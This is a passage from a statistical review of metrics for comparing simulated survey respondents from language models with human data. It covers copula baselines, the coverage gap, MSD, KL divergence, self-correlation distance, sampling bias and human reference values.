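A statistical method did as well as the best language model. A Gaussian copula draws a set of correlated normal variables for each artificial respondent, using correlations estimated from human data, and converts each variable into an answer so that every option is as common as it is among the human answers. Fitted only to the 163 employees whom the models did not simulate, it scored 0.82. The comparison favored the copula, because it was fitted to human answers to the same questions and those 163 employees were part of the reference. The result still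 shows that a score of 0.81 doesn't require simulating individual people.

The reliability part of the score illustrates how a summary of correlations can lose sensitivity. It compares Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer the questions on one scale. When all $K$ questions have equal variance and an average correlation of $\bar r$ with each other,

$$\alpha = \frac{K\bar r}{1 + (K-1)\bar r}$$

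The scale has 18 questions and a human alpha of 0.92, which corresponds to an average correlation between questions of about 0.39. Raising that correlation to 0.60 increases alpha only to 0.96, and lowering it to 0.29 reduces alpha only to 0.88. Either change lowers a model's score by 0.04 points out of 1. The follow-up study *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) reports a median reliability score of 0.96 for 47 generative models, so the models' correlations could still be much stronger or much weaker than the human ones.

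The first audit also compared factor structures. Factor analysis summarises a correlation matrix by a few underlying dimensions, and each question has a loading that measures its link to a dimension. Tucker's $\varphi$ compares two lists of loadings $a_i$ and $b_i$:

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \sum_i b_i^2}}$$

$\varphi$ can be high simply because all loadings are positive and fairly similar. If the human loadings are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and the model has the same numbers on the wrong questions, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, $\varphi$ is still 0.98. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore shuffled the questions many times and checked whether the real $\varphi$ exceeded the shuffled ones. On the work engagement scale, it did not for 10 of the 37 models.

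The follow-up study added newer generative models and fourteen "decision models", which return a probability for every point on each rating scale instead of text. MiniMax M2.7 had the highest score of the generative models on the correlation pattern, 0.807, practically the same as the copula's 0.805. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.923, and independent answers scored 0.

Decision models did worse, and the way they produce answers explains part of this. The covariance between two answers $X$ and $Y$ has one component within profiles and another between them:

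$$\text{Cov}(X,Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Cov}(X,Y \mid \text{profile})\big] + \text{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid \text{profile}],\, \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{profile}]\big)$$

When software draws each answer separately from its own probabilities, the component within profiles is zero, and all correlation must come from differences between the profiles. Sampling this way lowered the pattern score of every decision model, by more than half for seven of them. A generative model writes all 68 answers in one text, so later answers can depend on earlier ones. GPT-6 Luna, available in both forms, scored 0.566 as a generator and 0.339 as a decision model with rounded answers. The two versions also differed in prompt language and sampling settings, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

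In these audits, 13 of the 68 questions have reversed wording. The human answers to those questions were already reversed, so the revised scoring reverses the models' answers too before comparing them. This correction changed the ranking of the language models, although the main conclusion held. Reversing only one set of answers flips the sign of every correlation in that set between a reversed question and an ordinary one.

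### Correlations between groups

Some studies correlate questions across demographic groups instead of across individuals. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* averages each group's answers to each question, correlates every pair of questions across the groups, and then computes the Pearson correlation between the human correlations and the model's. The score is 1 if the correlations, such as the one between how religious groups are and how traditional they are about mothers' work, have the same relative sizes in both sets of answers.

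Such a score covers only the covariance between groups. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) demonstrate the consequence in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* with an artificial population called Marginals. For each demographic group, they drew the answers to 100 questions independently, using the shares of real people in that group who gave each answer. Within a group, an artificial respondent who doesn't believe in God is therefore as likely to believe in heaven as one who does. On American data from the World Values Survey, Marginals scored 0.994, while one half of the real respondents scored 0.995 against the other half. On the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES), both scores were 0.999.

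Kumagae and Kaneko also prove that this does not depend on the particular data. Shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a group does not change the group's averages, and the score uses only those averages, so it does not change either. Real human data shuffled this way would get a perfect score of 1.

The proof applies to this cross-group score and not to the self-correlation distance, which is computed from individual respondents. Shuffling answers within groups removes the correlations within each group, so the distance between the shuffled and the original human data would generally rise above zero. The cross-group score is still suitable for studying differences between groups, but it can't show whether a simulated sample contains realistic individuals.

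### Comparing whole respondents

A model can match people's correlation matrix exactly and still have a different joint distribution. Suppose people answer three yes/no questions independently, with each answer equally likely, so that all eight combinations are equally common. A model produces only the four combinations with an even number of yeses, again equally often. In both cases, every question is split 50–50 and every correlation between two questions is zero, but half the people give a combination of answers that the model never gives.

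Kumagae and Kaneko propose the respondent coverage gap, which compares complete sets of answers. It starts from the distance between two respondents, which is the average distance between their answers across all questions. The distance on a single question is the number of steps between the answers divided by the length of the scale if the options are ordered, and 0 for the same answer or 1 for different answers if they are not.

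For every human respondent, the researcher then finds the nearest artificial one. Let $d^{95}_{H \to G}$ be the 95th percentile of these distances, so that 95% of people have an artificial respondent at least that close, and let $d^{95}_{H \to H}$ be the same percentile for the distance from each person to the nearest other person. The coverage gap is

$$\text{RCG} = \frac{d^{95}_{H \to G}}{d^{95}_{H \to H}}$$

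If 95% of people are within 0.20 of another person, but the same share are only within 0.25 of an artificial respondent, the coverage gap is 1.25. The off-support ratio uses the distance from each artificial respondent to the nearest person, with the same denominator. It is above 1 when the sample contains artificial respondents unlike any real person. A coverage gap above 1 with an off-support ratio below 1 indicates contraction, where artificial respondents cluster around typical people and none closely resemble the unusual ones.

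Kumagae and Kaneko tested six models on 100 questions from each of the two American surveys. They formed 730 demographic groups from the World Values Survey and 603 from ANES, each defined by up to eight traits. Every model generated 100 respondents per group, answering one question at a time with up to three of the same respondent's earlier answers in the prompt. As a check, the researchers also scored separate samples of real people in the groups that were large enough.

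| Source of respondents | Coverage gap, World Values Survey | Off-support ratio, World Values Survey | Coverage gap, ANES | Off-support ratio, ANES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other real people | 1.001 | 1.001 | 1.000 | 1.002 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 0.946 | 1.091 | 0.976 |
| Marginals (independent answers) | 1.158 | 0.989 | 1.250 | 1.078 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.199 | 0.793 | 1.332 | 0.942 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.218 | 0.840 | 1.353 | 0.838 |
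| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.013 | 1.346 | 1.144 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.272 | 0.994 | 1.370 | 1.173 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.273 | 0.992 | 1.347 | 1.213 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.275 | 0.722 | 1.277 | 0.853 |

All six models cover real people less well than Marginals, which ignores every connection between questions. Three of the models show contraction on both surveys. Llama, for instance, produces respondents who are closer to real people than real people are to each other, but it still has the largest gap on the World Values Survey.

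This doesn't mean that the models combine answers worse than chance does, because Marginals has the correct human shares for every question in every group and the models don't. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers to match those shares, the gaps on the World Values Survey fell to between 1.126 and 1.150, slightly below the 1.158 for Marginals. Much of the original gap therefore came from errors on single questions. With those errors removed, the models' combinations of answers were only a little more realistic than independent draws, which is probably the more informative result. On ANES the improvement over Marginals was somewhat larger, up to 0.072.

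The copula's lead is partly due to its access to human data, since it was fitted to people from the same group it was tested on. In the groups large enough for this test, fitting it to other members of the group raised its gap on the World Values Survey from 1.047 to 1.088, still well below the gap of every language model.

Other settings changed the results, but not enough to reverse the comparison with the copula. Changing the temperature between 0.1 and 1.5 moved a model's gap by at most 0.033. Including all of a respondent's earlier answers in the prompt helped more, lowering the gap for every model on both surveys. In the subset of groups used for these tests, Gemma's gap on the World Values Survey fell from 1.205 to 1.113, clearly below Marginals (1.161) but still above the copula (1.040). Two larger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had gaps slightly below Marginals on ANES and above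 it on the World Values Survey, and both contracted further toward typical respondents.

The coverage gap also depends on choices that affect a ranking. With the median instead of the 95th percentile, Gemma's gap on the World Values Survey is 1.144, lower than the 1.229 for Marginals, because the median doesn't reflect the unusual people whom a contracted sample misses. Using more artificial respondents also lowers the gap, since fewer people are left without a near match. With 10,000 respondents per group instead of 100, Marginals scores 1.003 and the copula 0.847, so a score of 1 means human-level coverage only when the two samples are the same size.

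## What happens when several metrics score the same models

Each metric ignores something that another measures, so any two can disagree. Researchers have to score the same answers with several metrics to find out how often they do. Libovický did this with MSD, KL divergence and self-correlation distance, and published enough of the individual scores for readers to check the conclusions.

### Libovický's experiment

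Libovický started from the World Values Survey and left out questions about income, health and personal experience, which models would probably refuse to answer. Some of the other questions needed less personal wording, such as "human life" instead of "your life". This left 143 prompts in English, German and Czech. The human answers come from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Czechia, where people speak these languages, and from Iran and China as culturally distant cases.

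The four models are LLaMA 3, Mistral, EuroLLM (built for European languages) and Qwen 2.5, each with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. They all date from before 2025, so their absolute scores are mainly of historical interest, but the relationships between the metrics are more likely to hold for newer models.

Libovický used two kinds of prompt. A direct prompt asks for a number and nothing else, while a chain-of-thought prompt asks for a step-by-step justification before the number. The answers were either greedy or sampled at temperature 0.7 from the most probable tokens, those that together hold 90% of the probability. These are the scores for English prompts and American respondents:

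| Model and prompt | MSD, greedy | MSD, sampled | KL, greedy | KL, sampled | Self-correlation distance, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3, direct | 0.098 | 0.073 | 1.71 | 2.99 | 1.26 |
| LLaMA 3, chain of thought | 0.088 | 0.059 | 1.68 | 1.47 | 1.29 |
| Mistral, direct | 0.094 | 0.041 | 1.80 | 0.77 | 1.17 |
| Mistral, chain of thought | 0.188 | 0.022 | 1.95 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
| EuroLLM, direct | 0.165 | 0.059 | 1.91 | 0.72 | 1.56 |
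| EuroLLM, chain of thought | 0.130 | 0.125 | 1.76 | 0.97 | 1.74 |
| Qwen, direct | 0.082 | 0.074 | 1.66 | 1.27 | 2.13 |
| Qwen, chain of thought | 0.199 | 0.062 | 1.60 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

Greedy answers have no self-correlation distance because they never vary.

### Models compared with countries

Libovický also computed each metric between pairs of countries, which gives the model scores a scale:

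| Metric | Closest pair | Most distant pair |
|---|---|---|
| MSD | 0.009 (US and UK) | 0.069 (Germany and Iran) |
| KL divergence | 0.07 (US and UK) | 0.44 (Germany and Iran) |
| Self-correlation distance | 0.64 (Germany and China) | 0.95 (US and Iran) |

For the United States and the United Kingdom, KL divergence is 0.07 in one direction and 0.15 in the other.

How human the models look depends heavily on which of the three metrics is used. By MSD, five of the eight sampled setups are closer to Americans than Germans are to Iranians. By KL divergence, only Mistral with chain of thought is that close, and by self-correlation distance no setup is closer than the most distant pair of countries.

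Libovický describes LLaMA 3 with chain of thought as falling between Western and cross-cultural differences. This fits its MSD of 0.059, but its KL divergence of 1.47 is more than three times the largest value between any two countries. Mistral's MSD of 0.022 is within the range for pairs of Western countries (0.009 to 0.024), but its KL divergence of 0.26 is slightly above theirs (0.07 to 0.22).

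The country scores also show how the metrics relate when they compare two real populations. Across the 15 pairs of countries, MSD and KL divergence (averaged over its two directions) have a correlation of 0.96, so they carry nearly the same information. MSD and self-correlation distance are almost uncorrelated, at about −0.03. Germany and Iran, for example, are the most distant pair on MSD and KL divergence but have the second-smallest self-correlation distance, 0.66. Answers to different questions are only weakly correlated in both countries, so both correlation matrices contain mostly small numbers, and such matrices tend to be close to each other.

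### Where MSD and KL divergence disagree

MSD and KL divergence agree much less closely for the models. Libovický reports an overall Pearson correlation of 0.465 and a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.717. The Pearson correlation is 0.832 for Mistral, 0.691 for EuroLLM, 0.617 for Qwen and 0.276 for LLaMA 3. Libovický concludes that the two metrics capture somewhat different aspects of alignment for LLaMA 3.

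These figures pool different countries, languages and prompts, which hides how strongly the two metrics often correlate within a single setup. With English prompts and sampled answers, their correlation across the six countries is above 0.95 in five of the eight setups, including both of LLaMA 3's. The exceptions are EuroLLM with direct prompts (0.38) and with chain of thought (0.72), and Qwen with direct prompts (−0.06). Qwen's MSD in that setup ranges only from 0.065 to 0.081 across countries, which leaves little variation to correlate.

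MSD and KL divergence also agree on whether chain of thought helps. On the American data with sampled answers, chain of thought lowers both scores for LLaMA 3, Mistral and Qwen, and raises both for EuroLLM.

The disagreement appears when we rank different models. With chain of thought and sampling, the order from closest to farthest from Americans is:

| Metric | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
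|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | Mistral | LLaMA 3 | Qwen | EuroLLM |
| KL divergence | Mistral | EuroLLM | Qwen | LLaMA 3 |
| Self-correlation distance | Qwen | LLaMA 3 | Mistral | EuroLLM |

Mistral comes first on both MSD and KL divergence, but the order of the other three models is reversed between the two metrics. The most likely reason is that the models differ in how concentrated their answers are. LLaMA 3 may have reasonable averages but rarely or never give some of the options that people choose, like Model A in the running example. EuroLLM's averages are far off, but its answers may cover more of the scale. Libovický doesn't report the variance of each model's answers, so this explanation is an inference.

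### What direction and smoothing might explain

Libovický's description of KL divergence suggests the model-first direction, but he gives no smoothing rule. The score of 2.99 for LLaMA 3 with direct prompts is hard to explain in that direction. A model-first score can't exceed the average of $-\ln p_k$ over the model's answers, where $p_k$ is the share of people who gave the same answer. A score of 2.99 would mean that LLaMA 3 typically gave answers chosen by at most $e^{-2.99}$, or 5%, of Americans. Its greedy score of 1.71 corresponds to answers chosen by about 18%. If both scores were model-first, sampling would have to move the model toward much less popular answers while also bringing its averages closer to the human ones.

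A human-first score with smoothed counts would explain the pattern better, because that score depends on the number of answers. If the software adds 0.05 to every count, a model that always answers 3 in the running example scores 1.39 after one greedy answer and 5.32 after 100 sampled ones. If the code works this way, the KL scores for greedy and sampled answers aren't comparable, and a model with nearly constant answers can look much worse when sampled.

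The paper's text also conflicts with its results. It says that sampling often yields KL values two to three times higher than greedy decoding, but on the American data with English prompts, sampling raises KL divergence in only one of eight setups, LLaMA 3 with direct prompts. It lowers KL divergence in the other seven, with the largest drop, from 1.95 to 0.26, for Mistral with chain of thought. The sentence may have the two decoding methods reversed, since the paper goes on to argue that greedy decoding captures only a narrow part of the model's distribution.

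### Greedy decoding changes the ranking more than the metric does

Sampling lowers MSD in all eight setups, by only 4% for EuroLLM with chain of thought but by 88% for Mistral with chain of thought. That Mistral setup ranks second worst on MSD with greedy decoding and best with sampling. The rank correlation is −0.24 between greedy and sampled MSD, and 0.56 between sampled MSD and sampled KL divergence. In this small set, the decoding method therefore affects the ranking more than the choice between these two metrics does.

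Some of greedy decoding's disadvantage is arithmetic, because a greedy answer has to be one of the options, whereas an average of many answers can fall between them. If a model splits 51 to 49 between the two ends of a scale from 0 to 1 and the human average is at the midpoint, the squared gap is 0.25 for the greedy answer and almost zero for the average of the sampled answers. The difference in MSD therefore partly reflects this effect, not just how well each method represents the model. This assumes that the sampled scores compare averages, which the paper's description leaves unclear.

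With greedy decoding and chain of thought, switching EuroLLM from English to German prompts makes its match to Americans much worse by MSD, which rises from 0.130 to 0.369, but much better by KL divergence, which falls from 1.76 to 0.91. Answers outside the scale could cause this, because they would distort an average without counting toward any valid option. The paper doesn't explain how such answers were handled.

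### Is there a trade-off with self-correlation distance?

Libovický's main argument is that the setups that match people best on single questions often match them worst on how answers to different questions correlate. In the clearest example, which uses chain of thought and sampling, Mistral is much closer to people than LLaMA 3 on MSD (0.022 versus 0.059) and KL divergence (0.26 versus 1.47), but farther from them on self-correlation distance (1.62 versus 1.29).

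As general evidence of a trade-off, the paper reports that self-correlation distance has a correlation of −0.389 with MSD and −0.083 with KL divergence. The correlation with KL divergence is too close to zero to suggest a trade-off. The correlation with MSD is negative for LLaMA 3 (−0.368) and Mistral (−0.657), but positive for EuroLLM (0.279) and Qwen (0.120).

The overall figure may cover only LLaMA 3 and Mistral rather than all four models, because the caption of its table refers to "both models". The individual scores support this reading. With English prompts and sampled answers, the correlation across all six countries is −0.60 for LLaMA 3 and Mistral together, but 0.12 for all four models. If the caption is right, the overall correlations between MSD and KL divergence also cover only those two models.

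For the American data alone, MSD and self-correlation distance have a correlation of 0.33 across the eight sampled setups. With only eight points, a correlation would have to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The result doesn't establish that the two scores improve together, but it doesn't support a general trade-off either. Mistral with direct prompts has the lowest self-correlation distance of the eight setups and the second-lowest MSD, so a model can do comparatively well on both.

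Mistral's self-correlation distance does rise with chain of thought, from 1.17 to 1.62, while its MSD falls by almost half. The norm of its correlation matrix, which measures the overall strength of the correlations, rises from 1.77 to 2.80, while the norm for Americans is 1.66. Across the eight setups, self-correlation distance correlates at 0.90 with this norm, so the distance mostly reflects how strong the models' correlations are.

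The published numbers also allow a rough check of the pattern. If $d$ is the self-correlation distance, the cosine similarity between the model's and the humans' matrices is

$$\cos = \frac{\lVert R^M\rVert_F^2 + \lVert R^H\rVert_F^2 - d^2}{2\,\lVert R^M\rVert_F\,\lVert R^H\rVert_F}$$

This similarity is 1 when one matrix is a positive multiple of the other, even if their correlations differ in strength. With chain of thought and sampling, it is 0.86 for Mistral and 0.71 for LLaMA 3, compared with 0.88 for the United States and the United Kingdom. Inconsistencies in the published norms make these values approximate and could favour models with large norms. Still, the values suggest that Mistral's correlations mostly follow the human pattern but are too strong, while LLaMA 3's are about the right strength but follow that pattern less closely. If so, Mistral's larger distance doesn't mean that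 it is worse at reproducing which opinions go together.

### Jensen–Shannon and chi-square in a survey of security experts

Another pair of metrics gives conflicting results in a study of cybersecurity professionals. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, to simulate an existing survey of 20 practitioners about security alarms. They had each model produce ten artificial populations and compared the share giving each answer with the published human shares.

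All the models looked close to the practitioners when measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. Chi-square divergence ranked the models very differently and showed large mismatches for most of them. Giarimpampa and colleagues attribute the difference to chi-square's sensitivity to rare options, which the models gave too large a share.

If one of 20 surveyed practitioners chose an option, its human share is 5%. If a model gives that option 15%, it adds $0.10^2/0.05 = 0.20$ to chi-square with the human share as the denominator. The same ten-point error on an option that half the practitioners chose adds only 0.02, and if nobody chose the option, any model share above zero makes the score infinite. A single respondent can therefore have a large effect on the ranking, and some of the disagreement may come from sampling noise in the human data.

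Differences between metrics in the level of their scores are less informative than differences in ranking. Giarimpampa and colleagues convert the metrics into similarity scores, $1 - \text{JS}$ and $1/(1+\chi^2)$. In the running example, Model B scores 0.97 on the first (with base-2 logarithms) and 0.85 on the second, and Model A scores 0.55 and 0.15. Both models score lower on the second, although both formulas are applied to the same answers. Jensen–Shannon similarity can also be low, as it was in every year when the researchers simulated annual industry surveys from 2017 to 2025.

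### Total variation and Wasserstein distance usually rank models alike

Total variation and Wasserstein distance agreed much more closely in Grief-Albert and colleagues' comparison of base and post-trained models. They used 59 four-option questions on economic issues and averaged the errors over the general public and six demographic groups. When the models simulated individual answers, the two metrics ranked six models in the same order except for one swap between neighbours. When the models stated whole distributions, the rankings of seven models also differed by one swap, between two models whose Wasserstein distances were 0.603 and 0.605.

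The choice of metric matters much more for whether the base models beat a baseline that gives every option an equal share. The researchers compared the simulated answers of three base models with this baseline, once for the general public and once for each group. The models beat it in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 of 21 on total variation.

The ratio of Wasserstein distance to total variation explains the gap. It is the average number of steps a misplaced answer has to move, which is about 2.1 for equal shares, 1.6 to 1.7 for the base models and 1.5 for the post-trained ones. Base models misplace about as many answers as equal shares do, but by fewer steps. That advantage can disappear when the population is split between the two ends of the scale, as in the running example.

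### Comparisons between groups of questions

Metrics can also disagree about which topics a model handles badly. In Shankar and colleagues' study of Asian public opinion, GPT-4o-Mini's Wasserstein-based alignment score was 95.2% on non-religious questions and 90.2% on religious ones, which means the distance doubled from 0.048 to 0.098. Its Jensen–Shannon score was nearly the same for both. Gemini 2.5 Flash's alignment score was also lower on religious questions, at 89.9% compared with 94.6%, but its Jensen–Shannon score was slightly better on them. The claim that these models represent religious opinion less well therefore depends on the Wasserstein-based score.

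Such a difference may come from the number of answer options rather than from the models. If 20% of answers are one step from where they should be, the normalised Wasserstein distance is 0.20 on a two-option question and 0.05 on a five-option question, while option-by-option metrics can give the same value for both. A group with more two-option questions would therefore look worse by Wasserstein distance. Comparing the groups separately for each number of options would test this explanation.

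One table in the same study lists an alignment score of 0.95 and a Hellinger distance of 0.86 for Llama 3.2 and Taiwan, but these can't both be correct for the same questions. Total variation is at least the square of the Hellinger distance, so on average at least 74% of answers would have to move by one step or more to make the distributions match. On a five-option scale, this limits the alignment score to about 0.82. The two numbers probably describe different questions, since the text gives the high alignment scores for non-religious questions and discusses the other metrics for religious ones. The table also pairs each of its three models with a different country, so we can't use it to check whether the metrics rank models the same way.

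### Answer formats and other choices

In the study by Merzlyakova and colleagues, the ranking of models depended on the answer format as well as the metric. Mistral matched people best when models chose an option or wrote free text, but worst when they rated their agreement with each option on a scale. Gemma showed the reverse pattern.

The rating format changes the task as well as the presentation, because a model can agree with several options at once. The researchers average its ratings and rescale them to sum to 1. This tends to spread the shares more evenly, which can lower the distance even if the model has no better knowledge of human opinion. Merzlyakova and colleagues also found that option order and rating-scale length mainly affected Wasserstein distance, so a ranking by that metric is more sensitive to these formatting choices.

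Cummins (2025), in *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Data*, tested 252 combinations of choices for producing simulated samples. The combinations varied widely in how well they reproduced the rank order of participants, the distributions of answers and the correlations between scales. Those that did well on one of these often did badly on another, so a researcher who tunes a setup on one metric can't assume the others will improve.

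### When to expect agreement

MSD and KL divergence tend to agree when the answers have similar, reasonably wide spreads, as they do for pairs of countries. They also agree fairly well about changes within one model, but can rank models differently when those models concentrate their answers to different degrees. Total variation and Wasserstein distance usually rank models similarly on the same ordered questions. They disagree when one model's errors fall farther from the human answers on the scale than another's, or when the questions have different numbers of options. Jensen–Shannon and chi-square are most likely to disagree when some options have very few human answers. Self-correlation distance has no stable relationship with the single-question metrics, so a good score on one of those is weak evidence of a good self-correlation distance.

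## Sampling error and human reference values

Every score in the previous section comes from a limited number of answers. Random error in those answers pushes a distance up, even for a model whose true distribution matches the human one exactly. The errors don't cancel out because a distance can't be negative.

### What a perfect model scores

Suppose a model reproduces the human distribution on one question exactly, and a researcher samples $n$ answers from it. The sample average will still differ from the human average by chance, and the expected squared difference, which is the model's expected MSD, is $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the answers. In the running example the variance is 0.169 on the 0–1 scale, so the expected MSD is 0.017 with ten samples and 0.0017 with a hundred. If every question were as divided as this one, a perfect model of Americans sampled ten times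 per question would have an expected MSD about twice the MSD between the British and Americans (0.009).

Model-first KL divergence has a similar formula. When the two distributions are equal and $n$ is large, $2n$ times the divergence follows a chi-square distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom, where $K$ is the number of options, and the average of that distribution is $K-1$. So

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(\hat Q\,\|\,P)\big] \approx \frac{K-1}{2n}$$

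where $\hat Q$ holds the shares in the sample. With ten options and ten samples, this gives 0.45 nats, slightly more than the largest gap between any two of Libovický's countries. A hundred samples give 0.045. The formula is somewhat too low for small samples. If people choose all ten options equally often, the exact figure for ten samples is 0.53.

For the five-option question in the running example, a perfect copy of the human distribution has these expected scores:

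| Metric | Model B, without sampling error | Exact copy, 10 samples | Exact copy, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-to-average MSD | 0.0225 | 0.017 | 0.0017 |
| Model-first KL (nats) | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Wasserstein distance (steps) | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.15 |

With ten samples, the perfect copy scores worse than Model B's true score on two of the four metrics. Sampling error shrinks as $1/n$ for MSD and KL, but only as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for total variation and Wasserstein distance, so ten times as many samples cut the error in the latter two by a factor of about three. Without smoothing, human-first KL is infinite whenever the sample is missing at least one of the five options, which happens in about 64% of samples of ten.

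Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this upward bias, because the bias is present on every question. Averaging only evens out the random scatter between questions, so a score over 143 questions can look very stable and still be far too high.

### Few samples reward models that vary little

The upward push isn't the same for every model. The expected MSD of a model with average $m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$ is

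$$(m-h)^2 + \frac{\sigma_m^2}{n}$$

With $n = 1$ this is the answer-to-average formula. A larger $n$ shrinks the penalty for variance but doesn't remove it. With two samples, an exact copy of the human distribution has an expected MSD of 0.085, while a model that always answers 4 scores 0.0625. With three or more samples, the copy has the lower expected MSD.

Model-first KL behaves the same way, because the $K$ in its formula counts only the options the model uses. A model that always answers 3 has no sampling error. So a study with few samples per question favors models whose answers have collapsed onto one or two options.

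For MSD, subtracting $s^2/(n-1)$ from the squared gap on each question removes the bias, where $s^2$ is the variance of the $n$ sampled answers. The corrected value for a single question can be slightly negative. For model-first KL, one can subtract $(K-1)/2n$, where $K$ is the number of options that occur in the sample, but this works poorly when $n$ is not much larger than $K$.

Sampling error in the human shares is usually small. Even for Czechia, the smallest national sample in Libovický's study with 1,200 respondents, it adds only about 0.004 nats on a ten-option question. With human-first KL, it also adds the same amount to every model's score on average, so it doesn't favour any model.

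### Noise in a correlation matrix

Self-correlation distance needs far more answers than the other metrics. With $n$ respondents or model runs, two unrelated questions typically have a chance correlation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.02 for the 2,596 Americans and 0.1 for 100 model runs. An error of 0.1 is harmless in one correlation, but the distance adds up the squared errors for all 10,153 pairs of the 143 questions, counting each pair twice.

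If Libovický divided by $\sqrt{143}$, as the published norms suggest, the observed distance is roughly

$$d_{\text{observed}}^2 \approx d_{\text{true}}^2 + \frac{142}{n_M} + \frac{142}{n_H}$$

for $n_M$ model runs and $n_H$ respondents. Noise from the model side alone would then produce a distance of 1.19 with 100 runs, 0.69 with 300 and 0.38 with 1,000. (Strong correlations have smaller errors than weak ones, so these figures are a little high for models with rigid answers.) The human samples contribute much less. For the United States and Iran, taking out the noise lowers the distance from 0.95 to about 0.87.

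Sampling error matters for the finding that models are farther from people than people in different countries are from each other. LLaMA 3 with chain of thought and English prompts has a distance of 1.29 from the Americans. If that figure was calculated from 100 runs, the distance without noise is about 0.43, which would put the model closer to the Americans than any other country is. If it was calculated from 300 runs, the distance without noise is about 1.07 and the finding holds.

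The paper doesn't give the number of runs, but it was probably at least about 316. The smallest correlation norm in the paper is 0.67, for LLaMA 3 with direct German prompts, and with fewer runs noise alone would push the norm above that. The number could be lower if the code counts questions with constant answers as having correlations of zero, which would lower the norm. The paper's sample-size curves also suggest several hundred runs.

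At that number, noise explains part of the gap between models and countries but not all of it. Mistral's distance of 1.62 would still be about 1.45 with 300 runs, and Qwen's 2.13 would hardly change. The smaller gaps are less certain, and even the published figures don't always show a gap. The paper's text says that distances between models and people consistently exceed those between countries, but in its appendix, LLaMA 3 with German prompts and chain of thought is closer to the Chinese respondents (0.89) than the Americans are (0.92).

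To check whether a model's distance from human respondents is larger than sampling error alone would produce, researchers can draw a random sample of as many respondents as there are model runs. They can then compute that sample's distance from the remaining respondents and compare the model's distance with it.

### How many samples are enough

Libovický plotted MSD and KL divergence for LLaMA 3 against the American data as the number of samples grew. MSD settled to within 0.005 of its final value after about 100 samples. KL divergence needed several hundred samples to settle. Greedy answers gave a clearly different score at every sample size, so taking more samples doesn't remove the difference.

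The MSD result matches the formula's prediction. The variance of answers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25, so with 100 samples the bias is at most 0.0025. KL converges more slowly because of rare options. An option with a 1% probability has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 samples and a 5% chance of being absent from 300. Until it appears, a human-first score depends on the smoothing constant.

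Chain-of-thought answers needed fewer samples than direct ones. Libovický suggests that the reasoning adds structure and so reduces the variance between samples.

The paper recommends at least 100 samples. Its curves show that 100 is enough for MSD but not for KL divergence, and it includes no curve for self-correlation distance, the noisiest metric. Of the 25 earlier studies it lists, only four drew 100 samples, and the rest drew fewer.

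Kohli studied the related question of how many annotators a model needs to learn from. Kohli built training labels from the judgments of 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 of the people who had judged each example, ran the training 25 times for each number, and tested the models on other examples.

KL divergence improved little beyond 10 annotators, which gave 87% to 95% of the gain from 100. The correlation between model entropy and human entropy kept improving until somewhere between 20 and 50 annotators. Kohli's explanation is that KL depends mostly on the share of the most common answer, which a few annotators are enough to estimate well, whereas entropy also depends on the shares of less common answers.

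Ten annotators per example are too few to score a model by KL. Errors in the labels of thousands of training examples largely average out, but in scoring they accumulate. With three options and ten annotators, the bias is $2/20 = 0.10$ nats, about as large as the whole difference Kohli found between training on majority answers (0.226) and on full human shares (0.136). Kohli always scored against many annotators, and even the check that kept some annotators out of training left 20 per example for the test.

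### Human reference values

A distance of 0.39 means little without reference values, such as those the same metric gives for two groups of people and for a model with no information about the question.

Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, give both. Student assistants labelled passages from the debates as expressing solidarity with migrants, its opposite, both or neither, with four subtypes of solidarity and four of its opposite. For passages with at least three annotators, the researchers compared the distribution of human labels with the labels from language models. They also randomly split the annotators into two groups, ten times, and compared one group's labels with the other's.

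| Compared with human labels | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Other human annotators | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Votes of three models together | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Single models | 0.48–0.50 | 0.57–0.59 |
| Model labels shuffled across passages | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Shuffled labels are a better baseline here than equal shares because they keep the overall frequency of each label, so any improvement on 0.69 must come from reading the individual passage. The three models together cover about 88% of the distance from the shuffled baseline to the human value, and the single models cover 56% to 62%. Total variation gives nearly the same percentages.

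Sampling error accounts for much of the human value of 0.35, which looks poor for people who follow the same instructions. No passage had more than five annotators, so a split compares at most two people with three. If every annotator picked label X with a probability of 60% and label Y otherwise, all five would have identical tendencies, but the expected total variation between two of them and the other three would still be 0.36.

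The comparison also slightly favors the models, because three model votes are compared with all the annotators of a passage, while the human splits use smaller groups on both sides and so contain more noise. It would be fairer to compare three annotators with the rest, or one annotator with the rest in the case of a single model. Kostikova and colleagues compare one annotator with the rest, using the F1 score averaged over labels. Their results show that a model can exceed the human reference value even when its own score falls. On the original test passages, one annotator scored 0.78 against the others and GPT-4 scored 0.73. On older speeches, from the 1860s to the 1950s, GPT-4's score fell to 0.62, but the annotator's fell further, to 0.58.

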